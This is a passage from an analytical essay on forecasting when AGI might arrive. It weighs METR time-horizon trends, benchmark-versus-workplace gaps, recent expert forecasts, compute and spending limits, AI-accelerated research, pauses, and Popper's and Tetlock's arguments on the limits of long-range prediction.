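We also need a value for K. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are noisier, and that K is roughly 0.02 + 0.76g, where g is the yearly rate of improvement in natural logarithms. If the horizon doubles every seven months, g is about 1.19 and K is about 0.9, or 1.3 doublings a year. That rate of improvement is slightly faster than any in their data, but the best horizon at the end of each year from 2019 to 2025 also gives a K of about 0.9.

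The typical error after ten years is then 1.3 × √24.3, or about 6.4 doublings. Correlated shocks raise it to about 8.4. Allowing for the uncertainty in K, the 80% range is roughly twelve doublings on either side of the central forecast. The seven-month trend gives 17 doublings by 2036, so the range runs from about 5 to 29. At the low end, AI in 2036 would reliably complete tasks that take a person two or three weeks. The high end is close to the 30 doublings that the four-month trend gives. The formula is approximate because there are only seven yearly changes, but a more exact version would still give a wide range.

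The change in training compute suggests that even this range may be too narrow. With 58 years of data, the same method would have predicted a typical error of about a factor of five over twelve years. The actual error was a factor of about 370,000, nearly eight times the typical error on a logarithmic scale. Farmer and Lafond found that breaks in their trends were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts, but those were trends in production costs. Training compute also depends on how much companies decide to spend, which can change much faster than production costs.

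They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the full record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the middle of a boom cannot know which technologies will later stop improving and so cannot exclude them. The real risk of a stall is therefore higher than their data suggest.

Projecting trends over effort instead of time probably would not help much. Wright's law relates a technology's cost to how much of it people have made, while Moore's law relates cost to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up to Farmer and Lafond's work, found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

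### Benchmarks and real work

All of these projections assume that the horizon measures something useful. In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the horizon greatly overstates what AI can do in real work. OpenAI and Google had published data on how often AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths inside their own companies. Naam found that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

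He compared these with the 80% horizons that the ECI would predict from METR's data. The predictions were 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

METR had already warned about part of this gap. Its task times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the particular field can be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would leave a gap of three to four times. Some of the rest may come from how people use AI at work. A badly worded request can spoil a five-minute task as easily as a five-hour one, so the success rate may fall below 80% on short tasks even though AI completes many longer ones. Naam's adjustment should remove some of this effect, but he has to estimate its size.

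A constant 33-fold gap would add a delay of only about five doublings, or twenty months at the four-month rate and three years at the seven-month rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If performance on real work improves more slowly than performance on benchmarks, benchmark projections become more misleading every year. But four months is a very short period for estimating a slope, and Naam also mentions METR's finding that Anthropic's internal capability index has risen about twice as fast since October 2025.

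METR acknowledges several differences between its tasks and ordinary work, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*: a computer scores every task, no task involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. This goes too far, because an AI that can write a complex program is clearly more useful than one that cannot. Still, the differences all tend to make METR's tasks easier than real ones, and closer to the checkable work on which AI has improved fastest.

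In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar. AI that works alone, like a driverless car, has to be much more reliable than that, so the relevant trend is for 95% or 99% success. Marcus points out that nobody has the data to draw that trend.

METR may also have trouble extending its trend. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, so measuring stronger models will require longer tasks. Timing people on month-long projects is slow and expensive, and every new set of tasks can change the slope again. By 2036, a chart that appears to show one continuous trend may combine results from several different tests.

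## What do the forecasts of late 2026 say about the 2030s?

Many current forecasts extend the trends that METR and Epoch AI measure. As those trends steepened, several prominent forecasters who had expected AGI in the 2030s moved their forecasts to before 2030. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis said that AGI was five to ten years away, or between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. In May 2026 he suggested about 2030, and by October he was saying two to three years, according to Tom's Guide.

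### The newest forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has made one of the largest recent changes to its forecasts. It forecasts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect SAR in 2027, unless somebody substantially and deliberately slows development. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was about 2030.

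A SAR needs to be superhuman only at AI research. The project's nearest equivalent to AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could do all white-collar work. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the group's estimate of a 35–65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028. He thinks the group is slightly too aggressive. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

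Lifland's median moved by about three years. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) mistakenly reports that the group brought its timeline forward by five months. That figure is how far the present speed-up from AI is ahead of the speed-up in the *AI 2027* scenario.

The group had moved its dates the other way less than a year earlier. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a January 2026 article on a Romanian news site, reports that the group then expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Revising forecasts in response to evidence is good practice, but forecasts that change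 by years within months need wide margins of error in both directions.

Shane Legg has raised his chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine that does not quote him directly. Legg normally uses "AGI" to mean an AI that can do the kinds of intellectual tasks that people typically can, which is a much lower bar than TED-AI.

Nathan Benaich, an investor, went further in his *State of AI Report* of 8 October, whose last prediction is "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year, and of last year's ten he marked two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. This one comes with no definition of AGI, as Jason Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, so nobody will be able to grade it.

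Some of the best-known sceptics give dates close to these. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. That puts it in the mid-2030s, though people at AI companies considered the forecast pessimistic. LeCun estimated in 2024 that AGI would take at least another decade, which makes 2034 the earliest likely date.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to arrive | Median or stated date | Before 2030 | In the 2030s | Later or never |
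|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR, if nobody slows development | 2027 | Over 50% | – | – |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | – | At least 35–65% | – | – |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | AI that does typical human intellectual tasks | By 2028 | At least 65% | At most 35% | At most 35% |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | – | – | – |
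| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system that passes four set tests | October 2032 | – | – | – |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AI that does any economically valuable task | About 2035 | – | – | – |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | AI that does every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | – | – | – |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI that beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if it comes before 2100 | – | – | – |
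| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if it comes before 2100 (80% likely) | Under 20% | Under 20% | About 80% |

The forecasters differ in their interests as well as their definitions. Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI, and a near date helps it attract investors and staff. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously. Their dates may still be right, and people inside the companies see unreleased models, but these interests are a reason to give their dates less weight than the same dates from an equally knowledgeable outsider.

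### What an early median leaves for the 2030s

Legg's 65% leaves at most a 35% chance that AGI arrives in 2029 or later, or never. Suppose that a fifth of this falls in 2029, leaving 28% at the start of the 2030s, and that three quarters of the remainder falls within the decade. AGI then has a 21% chance of arriving in the 2030s, compared with 26% in the distribution Legg published in 2011. The chance has fallen because he has become more confident in roughly the same date.

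Legg, Hassabis and the AI Futures Project therefore put the most likely time for AGI before 2030. The LEAP experts expect it later. Their percentiles imply a chance of about 20% by the end of 2039 and, by linear interpolation, another 18% during the 2040s. If the experts give at least a 3% chance to the years before 2030, the 2040s are slightly more likely than the 2030s.

The Metaculus forecast most clearly makes the 2030s the most likely decade for AGI. Its median was about 6.2 years away in July 2026. If the waiting time follows a log-normal curve, the probability of each decade depends on σ, the curve's spread. Even with σ at 1.2, more than three times the value in Legg's 2011 forecast, the probability is about 43% for the 2030s and 31% for the years before them. A narrower curve would make the 2030s more likely. Karpathy's date also makes the 2030s the most likely decade, unless he is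 extremely unsure of it. Alexander's median is in the 2030s too, but his curve is so wide that the decade is only about as likely as the three years before it.

### How forecasters treat a new paradigm

Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three archetypes: scaling maximalists, paradigm-shift advocates and economic skeptics. Forecasters in each group treat the possibility of a new paradigm differently.

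Scaling maximalists expect today's methods to reach AGI with more compute and steady improvement. The AI Futures Project is close to this view. Its model treats any new paradigm as part of a trend in "effective compute" rather than modeling it separately. Effective compute counts a better algorithm as extra hardware, so a method that gets the same result from a tenth of the compute is equivalent to ten times as many chips.

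The difficult step is to decide how much effective compute a milestone needs. The group originally used METR's time horizon for programming tasks. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other measures, the revenue of AI companies and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. They prefer uplift, and extend the trend in uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means that AI makes no difference:

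time needed = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift the milestone requires and D is the doubling time. If AI now doubles engineers' speed (u = 1), the milestone requires a ninefold speed (U = 8) and D is six months, the milestone is three doublings, or eighteen months, away. Adding measures protects the forecast against a fault in any one of them, but protects it less against a change of paradigm, which could change all three trends at once.

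People who think AGI needs a different method, such as LeCun, rarely estimate when somebody will find it. Hassabis expects one or two more breakthroughs but gives a single date for AGI, so outsiders cannot tell how likely he thinks each breakthrough is, or how far to move the date if one has not appeared by 2028.

Some forecasters have treated a breakthrough as a separate route. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) described it as unlikely that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Most of the remaining ways to fully automate AI research by then involved a large, trend-breaking breakthrough. Separating the routes is a better way to structure a forecast because a reader can change one part without discarding the rest. Alexander's rule for waiting times allows the breakthrough route to be estimated separately for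 the 2030s. Combined with a development time, it gave a 12–20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039 if LLMs fail.

Economic skeptics doubt that a capable AI would quickly change the economy. Sarma and colleagues cite the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. They add that AI may spread faster, because companies can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. If the obstacles are regulation, liability and the slow reorganisation of firms, they apply to any kind of AI, so a new paradigm hardly changes the skeptics' forecast.

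Surveys and Metaculus fit none of the three groups, because each respondent decides privately how much a new paradigm matters. A median of 2050 could come from people who expect LLMs to improve slowly, or from people who expect LLMs to fail and a successor to arrive in the 2040s. If LLMs stall in 2028, the people who expected slow progress should move their dates later, but those who expected the stall might not move theirs at all.

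### Slower growth in money, power and people

Projections into the 2030s often assume that the resources behind AI will keep growing as they have in the 2020s. Todd argued in March 2025 that this growth could last until about 2028, and perhaps until 2032, before money, electricity, chips and skilled researchers became too scarce. In Todd's view, either AI will by then be good enough to speed up research substantially or progress will slow, so the yearly chance of AGI peaks around 2030 and falls afterwards.

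The four largest technology companies plan to spend $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than they spent in 2025. If their annual spending kept growing at that rate, it would exceed $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of current US GDP. Companies might spend that much if AI were already doing much of the economy's work, but they could not do so on the promise of future products.

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI examined four physical limits on the largest training runs: electric power, chip production, the supply of data, and the time signals take to pass through a very large network. Power was the tightest limit, followed by chips. They concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute of Grok 4. If training compute quadruples each year, developers would reach that size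 near the end of 2029. After that, the largest runs could grow only as fast as the world builds power stations and chip factories.

A rough model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that AGI needs some unknown amount of compute, and that each fourfold increase has a 10% chance of being enough. If compute grows fourfold every year throughout the 2030s, the chance that AGI arrives during the decade, given that it has not come before, is

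1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If compute instead grows by 40% a year, about as fast as chips get cheaper, it quadruples only 2.4 times in the decade, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.9²·⁴, or about 23%. This overstates the drop because the model leaves out better algorithms, although algorithmic progress could slow too if companies stop adding researchers and compute for experiments.

Slower growth would affect LLMs more than it would affect a successor, which could grow for several years inside existing data centres. The slowdown therefore reduces the chance that LLMs reach AGI in the 2030s much more than it reduces the chance that another method does.

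AGI could arrive soon even if progress slows. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 but still gave a median of three years to AGI.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI, could offset the slowdown. The main evidence that it has begun is METR's report of 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's list of what they saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic progress, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

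METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. METR estimates that progress became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its broader judgement was that progress was "around twice" as fast as before, and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

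METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026, although other causes probably played a large part at first. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

Staff at Anthropic gave a much higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls they estimated the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure of a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster.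 The higher and lower figures can both be roughly right, because if AI did half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8, times as fast.

The estimate has several weaknesses:

- It depends on how METR scores the difficulty of the tests. Under other assumptions the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and at the low end there is hardly anything to explain.
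- The index consists mostly of well-defined tasks with checkable answers, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. METR also thinks that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.
- Public models show the change less clearly. The estimate was about 1.7 times before METR added Anthropic's newest unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.
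- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the evidence about compute.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question METR's independence, because it can do such work only while Anthropic cooperates. But an evaluator that wanted to please a company calling for slower AI development could have made its results either less or more alarming, so it is hard to say which way any bias would go.

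METR's finding contradicts Todd's suggestion earlier in the year, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the jump in performance with Mythos might have come from an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute. Todd also thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress a lot. If METR is right about compute, the acceleration could last longer than Todd feared. However, the public cannot check METR's finding, and Naam's figures show that performance on real tasks inside OpenAI improved much more slowly than benchmark trends predicted, which suggests slower progress.

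The result surprised well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this about a 4% chance. Such people can reasonably change their forecast dates a good deal. Mowshowitz replies that the companies had been reporting much the same thing for months, so anyone who changed their mind only in November had been ignoring evidence.

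Extrapolating from faster progress to a SAR in 2027 assumes that the acceleration will continue. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR also cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. People still choose the research directions, and good judgement about which ideas to try may be the last part of the job that AI learns.

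Finding a new paradigm requires that judgement. AI is now good at improving a system when a test can show whether a change helped. But an unfamiliar method usually does badly on such tests at first, as neural networks did for decades, so AI could double the rate at which LLMs improve but help much less in producing their successor.

Suppose, though, that AI doubles the pace of all AI research from the beginning of 2027. Under Alexander's rule, with LLMs nine years old, the chance that somebody invents a successor before 2030 rises from 25% to 40%. The chance that it happens in the 2030s stays at 34%, because almost all the probability added before 2030 comes from the years after 2039.

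The effect on AGI is larger, because faster research also shortens development. A method that would have taken seven years to develop takes three and a half, so the first papers can appear as late as the middle of 2036 and still lead to AGI by the end of 2039. The nine and a half years from the start of 2027 to the middle of 2036 contain 19 years' worth of research at the old pace. The chance of an invention in time is therefore 19/(19 + 9), or 68%, compared with 40% without the speed-up. Halving this for the risk that the next paradigm is the wrong one gives 34%. All of it falls in the 2030s, since a method invented after 2026 could not produce AGI before the middle of 2030. AI R&D automation therefore raises the chance that a new paradigm reaches AGI in the 2030s, but lowers the chance that LLMs do, because it makes them more likely to get there earlier.

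### Pauses and regulation

A deliberate slowdown would shift some of the probability of AGI arriving from the late 2020s to the 2030s. Calls for one increased in the autumn of 2026. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the leading companies to slow down together. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. In November, Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, called for a pause until researchers have made AI safer and more secure.

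By early December, companies were still releasing stronger models. thezvi's *AI #197* describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the newest of them, and the same week's news included a second essay by Amodei on what legislation should contain. Support for slowing down has so far led to proposals but little delay.

Forecasts differ in whether they account for this possibility. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 is conditional on no substantial slowdown. If a forecaster gives a SAR a 60% chance in 2027 without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. The forecast changes from "likely" to "unlikely" even though the forecaster's view of the technology is the same. LEAP's forecasts should already include the chance of regulation, because the panel was asked what will happen.

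How a pause in AI development would affect the chance of AGI in the 2030s depends on the forecaster's original timeline. Suppose Legg's curve reaches a 50% chance of AGI at the end of 2027. If every leading company stopped for the next two years, the whole curve would move two years later. The chance of AGI before 2030 would fall from 72% to 50%, and the chance that it arrives in the 2030s would rise from 21% to about 40%. For the LEAP experts, the same pause would move some probability from the 2030s into the 2040s.

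A two-year pause would probably delay AGI by less than two years. Factories would keep making chips, and researchers would keep looking for better algorithms unless the rules also covered small experiments. When training resumed, companies could use both at once. A pause by only some companies would delay AGI even less, since others could catch up.

Rules designed for LLMs could also miss a new paradigm. A limit on very large training runs would hardly affect the small, efficient system that Byrnes expects. OpenAI has proposed tracking progress by its base models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. That could work well for pacing LLMs, but an AI that learns by trial and error, like the one David Silver's company is trying to build, might not predict text at all.

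## How much can any ten-year forecast tell us?

If AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, forecasting its date partly means forecasting future discoveries. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that forecasting such discoveries is impossible.

### The argument that nobody can predict new knowledge

Popper gave the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that history follows laws we could use to foretell it. In outline:

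1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history, to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

Popper argued for the second step on the grounds that anyone who could work out today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. He thought this applied to any predictor, including a calculating machine trying to predict its own future results. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with a Stone Age man who predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and realises that he has just invented it.

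The physicist David Deutsch extended the argument to probabilities in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In Russian roulette, we know the possible outcomes and the chance of each. Deutsch thinks we know neither for the future of civilisation, because the knowledge that will shape it does not exist yet. People in 1900, for example, had not thought of nuclear power, so they could not have judged how likely it was.

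The usual reply is that we can estimate how often discoveries happen without knowing what they will be. MacIntyre's man could have predicted, without inventing anything, that within ten years somebody would find a way for two people to move a load that then took six. Definitions of AGI likewise describe what a system can do and leave open how it works. This also partly answers Deutsch, because AGI will either arrive by 2036 or not, and a forecaster can divide the probability between those two outcomes without listing every discovery that might lead to AGI.

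Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen about threefold a year, mostly through many small improvements. Nobody can say what next year's improvements will be, but people have projected their combined effect with some success. Genewein and colleagues expect these improvements and cheaper chips to cut the cost of running a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, even without a new paradigm, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. If the trend stopped after five years, it would still cost only about $1 million.

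The reply is much weaker for rare, large discoveries. Suppose discoveries arrive at random at a steady average rate. If we expect 100 small ones in ten years, the actual number will typically be within about ten of that. If we expect one large one, there is a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. We also have to know how many large discoveries AGI needs, which is hard to judge without knowing what they are.

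Genewein and colleagues come close to Popper's position. They consider it nearly impossible to predict true paradigm shifts or their effects. Of the routes beyond AGI that they examine, they think only the scaling of compute, models and data has a history that forecasters can fit a model to. But they warn against ignoring paradigm shifts just because they are hard to forecast. They suggest studying the theoretical limits of intelligence, which should apply to any method.

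Popper's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a precise forecast of AGI that depends on a new paradigm, but it does not rule out every forecast, and it gives no reason to think AGI is far away. In a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Deutsch himself found it plausible that AGI needs only one more idea, though he thought it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

### What follows from not knowing

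In the seven-year dispute with Byrnes, the sceptic used Deutsch's point to defend the words "extremely unlikely", arguing that nobody can know the content of new science and that guessing probabilities about it is nearly pointless.

Byrnes rightly answered that if nobody can know how long something will take, nobody has grounds for saying that it will almost certainly take more than seven years. The sceptic put the chance of AGI in the seven years to 2032 below 0.1%. If the chance were the same every year, even 0.1% over seven years would mean an average wait of about 7,000 years. The sceptic could reply that the chance is not constant, because a new paradigm needs time to develop. But the sceptic would then be claiming to know something about development times, and would need evidence for it.

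Byrnes's starting point of roughly 50% depends on the example of LLMs, which he offered only as suggestive evidence. Ignorance about development times can't justify the figure, because a forecaster who knows nothing about them could just as easily assign 50% to finishing within three years as to finishing within fourteen. Those two answers contradict each other unless there is no chance of finishing between the third year and the fourteenth.

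### Long-range forecasts in other fields

Some forecasts of ten years or more in other fields are now old enough to check. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies that had scored large numbers of them. His employer, Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how much its grants could rely on such forecasts. He learned very little from the record.

Many of the old forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. This could mean a universal vaccine, a single vaccine against several diseases, or just wide use of ordinary vaccines. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and often nobody planned to check the results, so they had little reason to try hard.

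Even a precise forecast is hard to judge without something to compare it with. A 1972 forecast of 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by 2000 was close to the actual figure of about 370. But the level was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast overestimated the increase by about a quarter.

Muehlhauser commissioned a study that aimed to score at least 400 long-range forecasts, but its scoring rules produced strange results. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations on Earth would have in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. It treated a prediction about conditions in a given year as a prediction of when those conditions would begin. Fye and colleagues (2013) had earlier concluded that long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser did not find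 their model of random guessing convincing either.

Muehlhauser had more confidence in the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has collected forecasts of world politics since the 1980s. Tetlock has written that the accuracy of his experts "declined toward chance five years out", which people sometimes take to mean that forecasts beyond five years are worthless. Muehlhauser checked the scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected. Experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes over one or two years and about 13% over longer periods, mostly three to five years. The experts were not very good at either range, but they kept most of their skill over the longer one.

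Most questions in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project were about events one to six months away. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants were no better than chance at choosing the more likely answer. Superforecasters were much better than chance, and about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods, though the project could not test that.

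### Forecasts over 25 years

By 2022, Tetlock could score some forecasts that people had made at least 25 years earlier. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change or regions would secede.

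The table shows average Brier scores (lower is better) across all three periods. The last column gives the score a forecaster would have earned by knowing in advance how often such events would happen and answering every question with that frequency.

| Forecasters | Brier score | Always giving the true frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.078 |
| Other people, on proliferation | 0.057 | 0.076 |
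| Experts on borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| Other people, on borders and secession | 0.092 | 0.128 |

Every group's forecasts were more accurate than a forecast based on the actual frequency of events, which nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known. Experts did much better than other people on nuclear weapons, mainly because they were better at telling which countries were likely to build them. On borders, expertise made no significant difference, and errors grew with the length of the forecast 2.5 times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

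These results disprove the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but they depend on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so one different government decision could have changed the scores noticeably. The experts' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also built a bomb, but disappeared when they assumed that a nuclear war had happened. They also acknowledge that participants answered in a hurry, on a scale with no option between 0% and 10%.

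More importantly for AGI, Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose to forecast things that change slowly. They compare this to the work of a structural engineer, who cannot say when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the risk rises with the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations. Engineers have many houses to learn from, and proliferation experts had several earlier weapons programmes. A country also needs years of visible preparation to build a bomb. AGI based on larger LLMs would require some visible preparation, such as new data centres and power stations, but a new paradigm might involve almost none until late in its development.

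The study also describes a mistake that is easy to make over ten years. If an event has probability f each year and the years are independent, its probability over T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

People tend to underestimate how fast small yearly risks accumulate. A 1% yearly risk adds up to 63% over a century, and someone who gives AGI a 3% chance each year should give it a 26% chance over ten years. A forecaster can therefore be right every January that AGI will probably not arrive that year and still be wrong to dismiss it for the decade.

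### Why AGI is harder to forecast than most things

Forecasters improve by finding out whether they were right, and nobody can yet do this for AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI's arrival in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had failed. Forecasters can practise on shorter-term questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, but skill at these may not carry over to a vague question about the distant future. Sarma and colleagues also find no evidence about whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject matters more for AGI than superforecasters' knowledge of forecasting, so there is no principled way to weight the two groups when they disagree.

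Even AGI's arrival will tell us little about who was forecasting well. Suppose one person gives AGI a 60% chance by 2036 and another gives it 20%. If it arrives by then, the evidence favours the first person by only three to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by two to one. A weather forecaster gets a result like this every day and soon builds up a record, but AGI's first arrival can provide only one result.

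Having more forecasters helps less than it might seem. If each forecast has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As the number of forecasters n grows, the variance of their average error falls towards ρσ², where σ² is the variance of each forecaster's error and ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. With a correlation of only 0.2, the average of thousands of forecasts is no more accurate than the average of five independent ones. The 0.2 is an illustration, but AGI forecasters' errors probably are correlated. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives. They add that single teams or individuals built most of the influential models, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results.

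The tests that forecasters rely on are not always independent either. OpenAI funded the math benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's results. Outside forecasters had no way to take this arrangement into account, though it doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore said that his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every chipmaker knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up. The industry based its plans on the law, so part of the law's regularity came from companies working to a shared schedule. This makes it weaker evidence that technological trends continue by themselves. Early dates for AGI may attract money and people that make early arrival more likely. They may also alarm governments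 into slowing AI down, which could make the forecasts wrong.

Sarma and colleagues rate how robust the available signals are. They rate investment, trends in compute, and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates as high, the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and any specific date for AGI as low. The high rating for the movement of forecasts seems too generous, given how much forecasters have in common. The low rating for specific dates is easier to defend. LLMs drafted most of the report, with people directing and checking the work, so its judgements deserve a little more scrutiny than usual.

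### What a wide forecast is good for

A forecast that spreads AGI's arrival over several decades is still informative, because it rules out both near certainty that AGI will come by 2036 and near certainty that it won't. The logarithmic rule that Tetlock and colleagues use alongside the Brier score also penalizes misplaced near certainty heavily. The penalty is −ln(f) if an event with forecast probability f happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. If the true chance is 20%, a forecaster who says 20% has an expected penalty of 0.50. Saying 40% raises the penalty to 0.59, while saying 1% raises it to 0.93. Someone with little evidence should therefore worry much more about giving an extreme answer than about being wrong by a factor of two.

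Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should doubt long timelines if AI completes several-week software projects without help, or if it does more than half of AI research. To judge whether today's methods are enough, they would look at how well models that cost $10 billion or more to train handle genuinely new kinds of problems. If those models remained unreliable despite the extra compute, the case for a new paradigm would be stronger.

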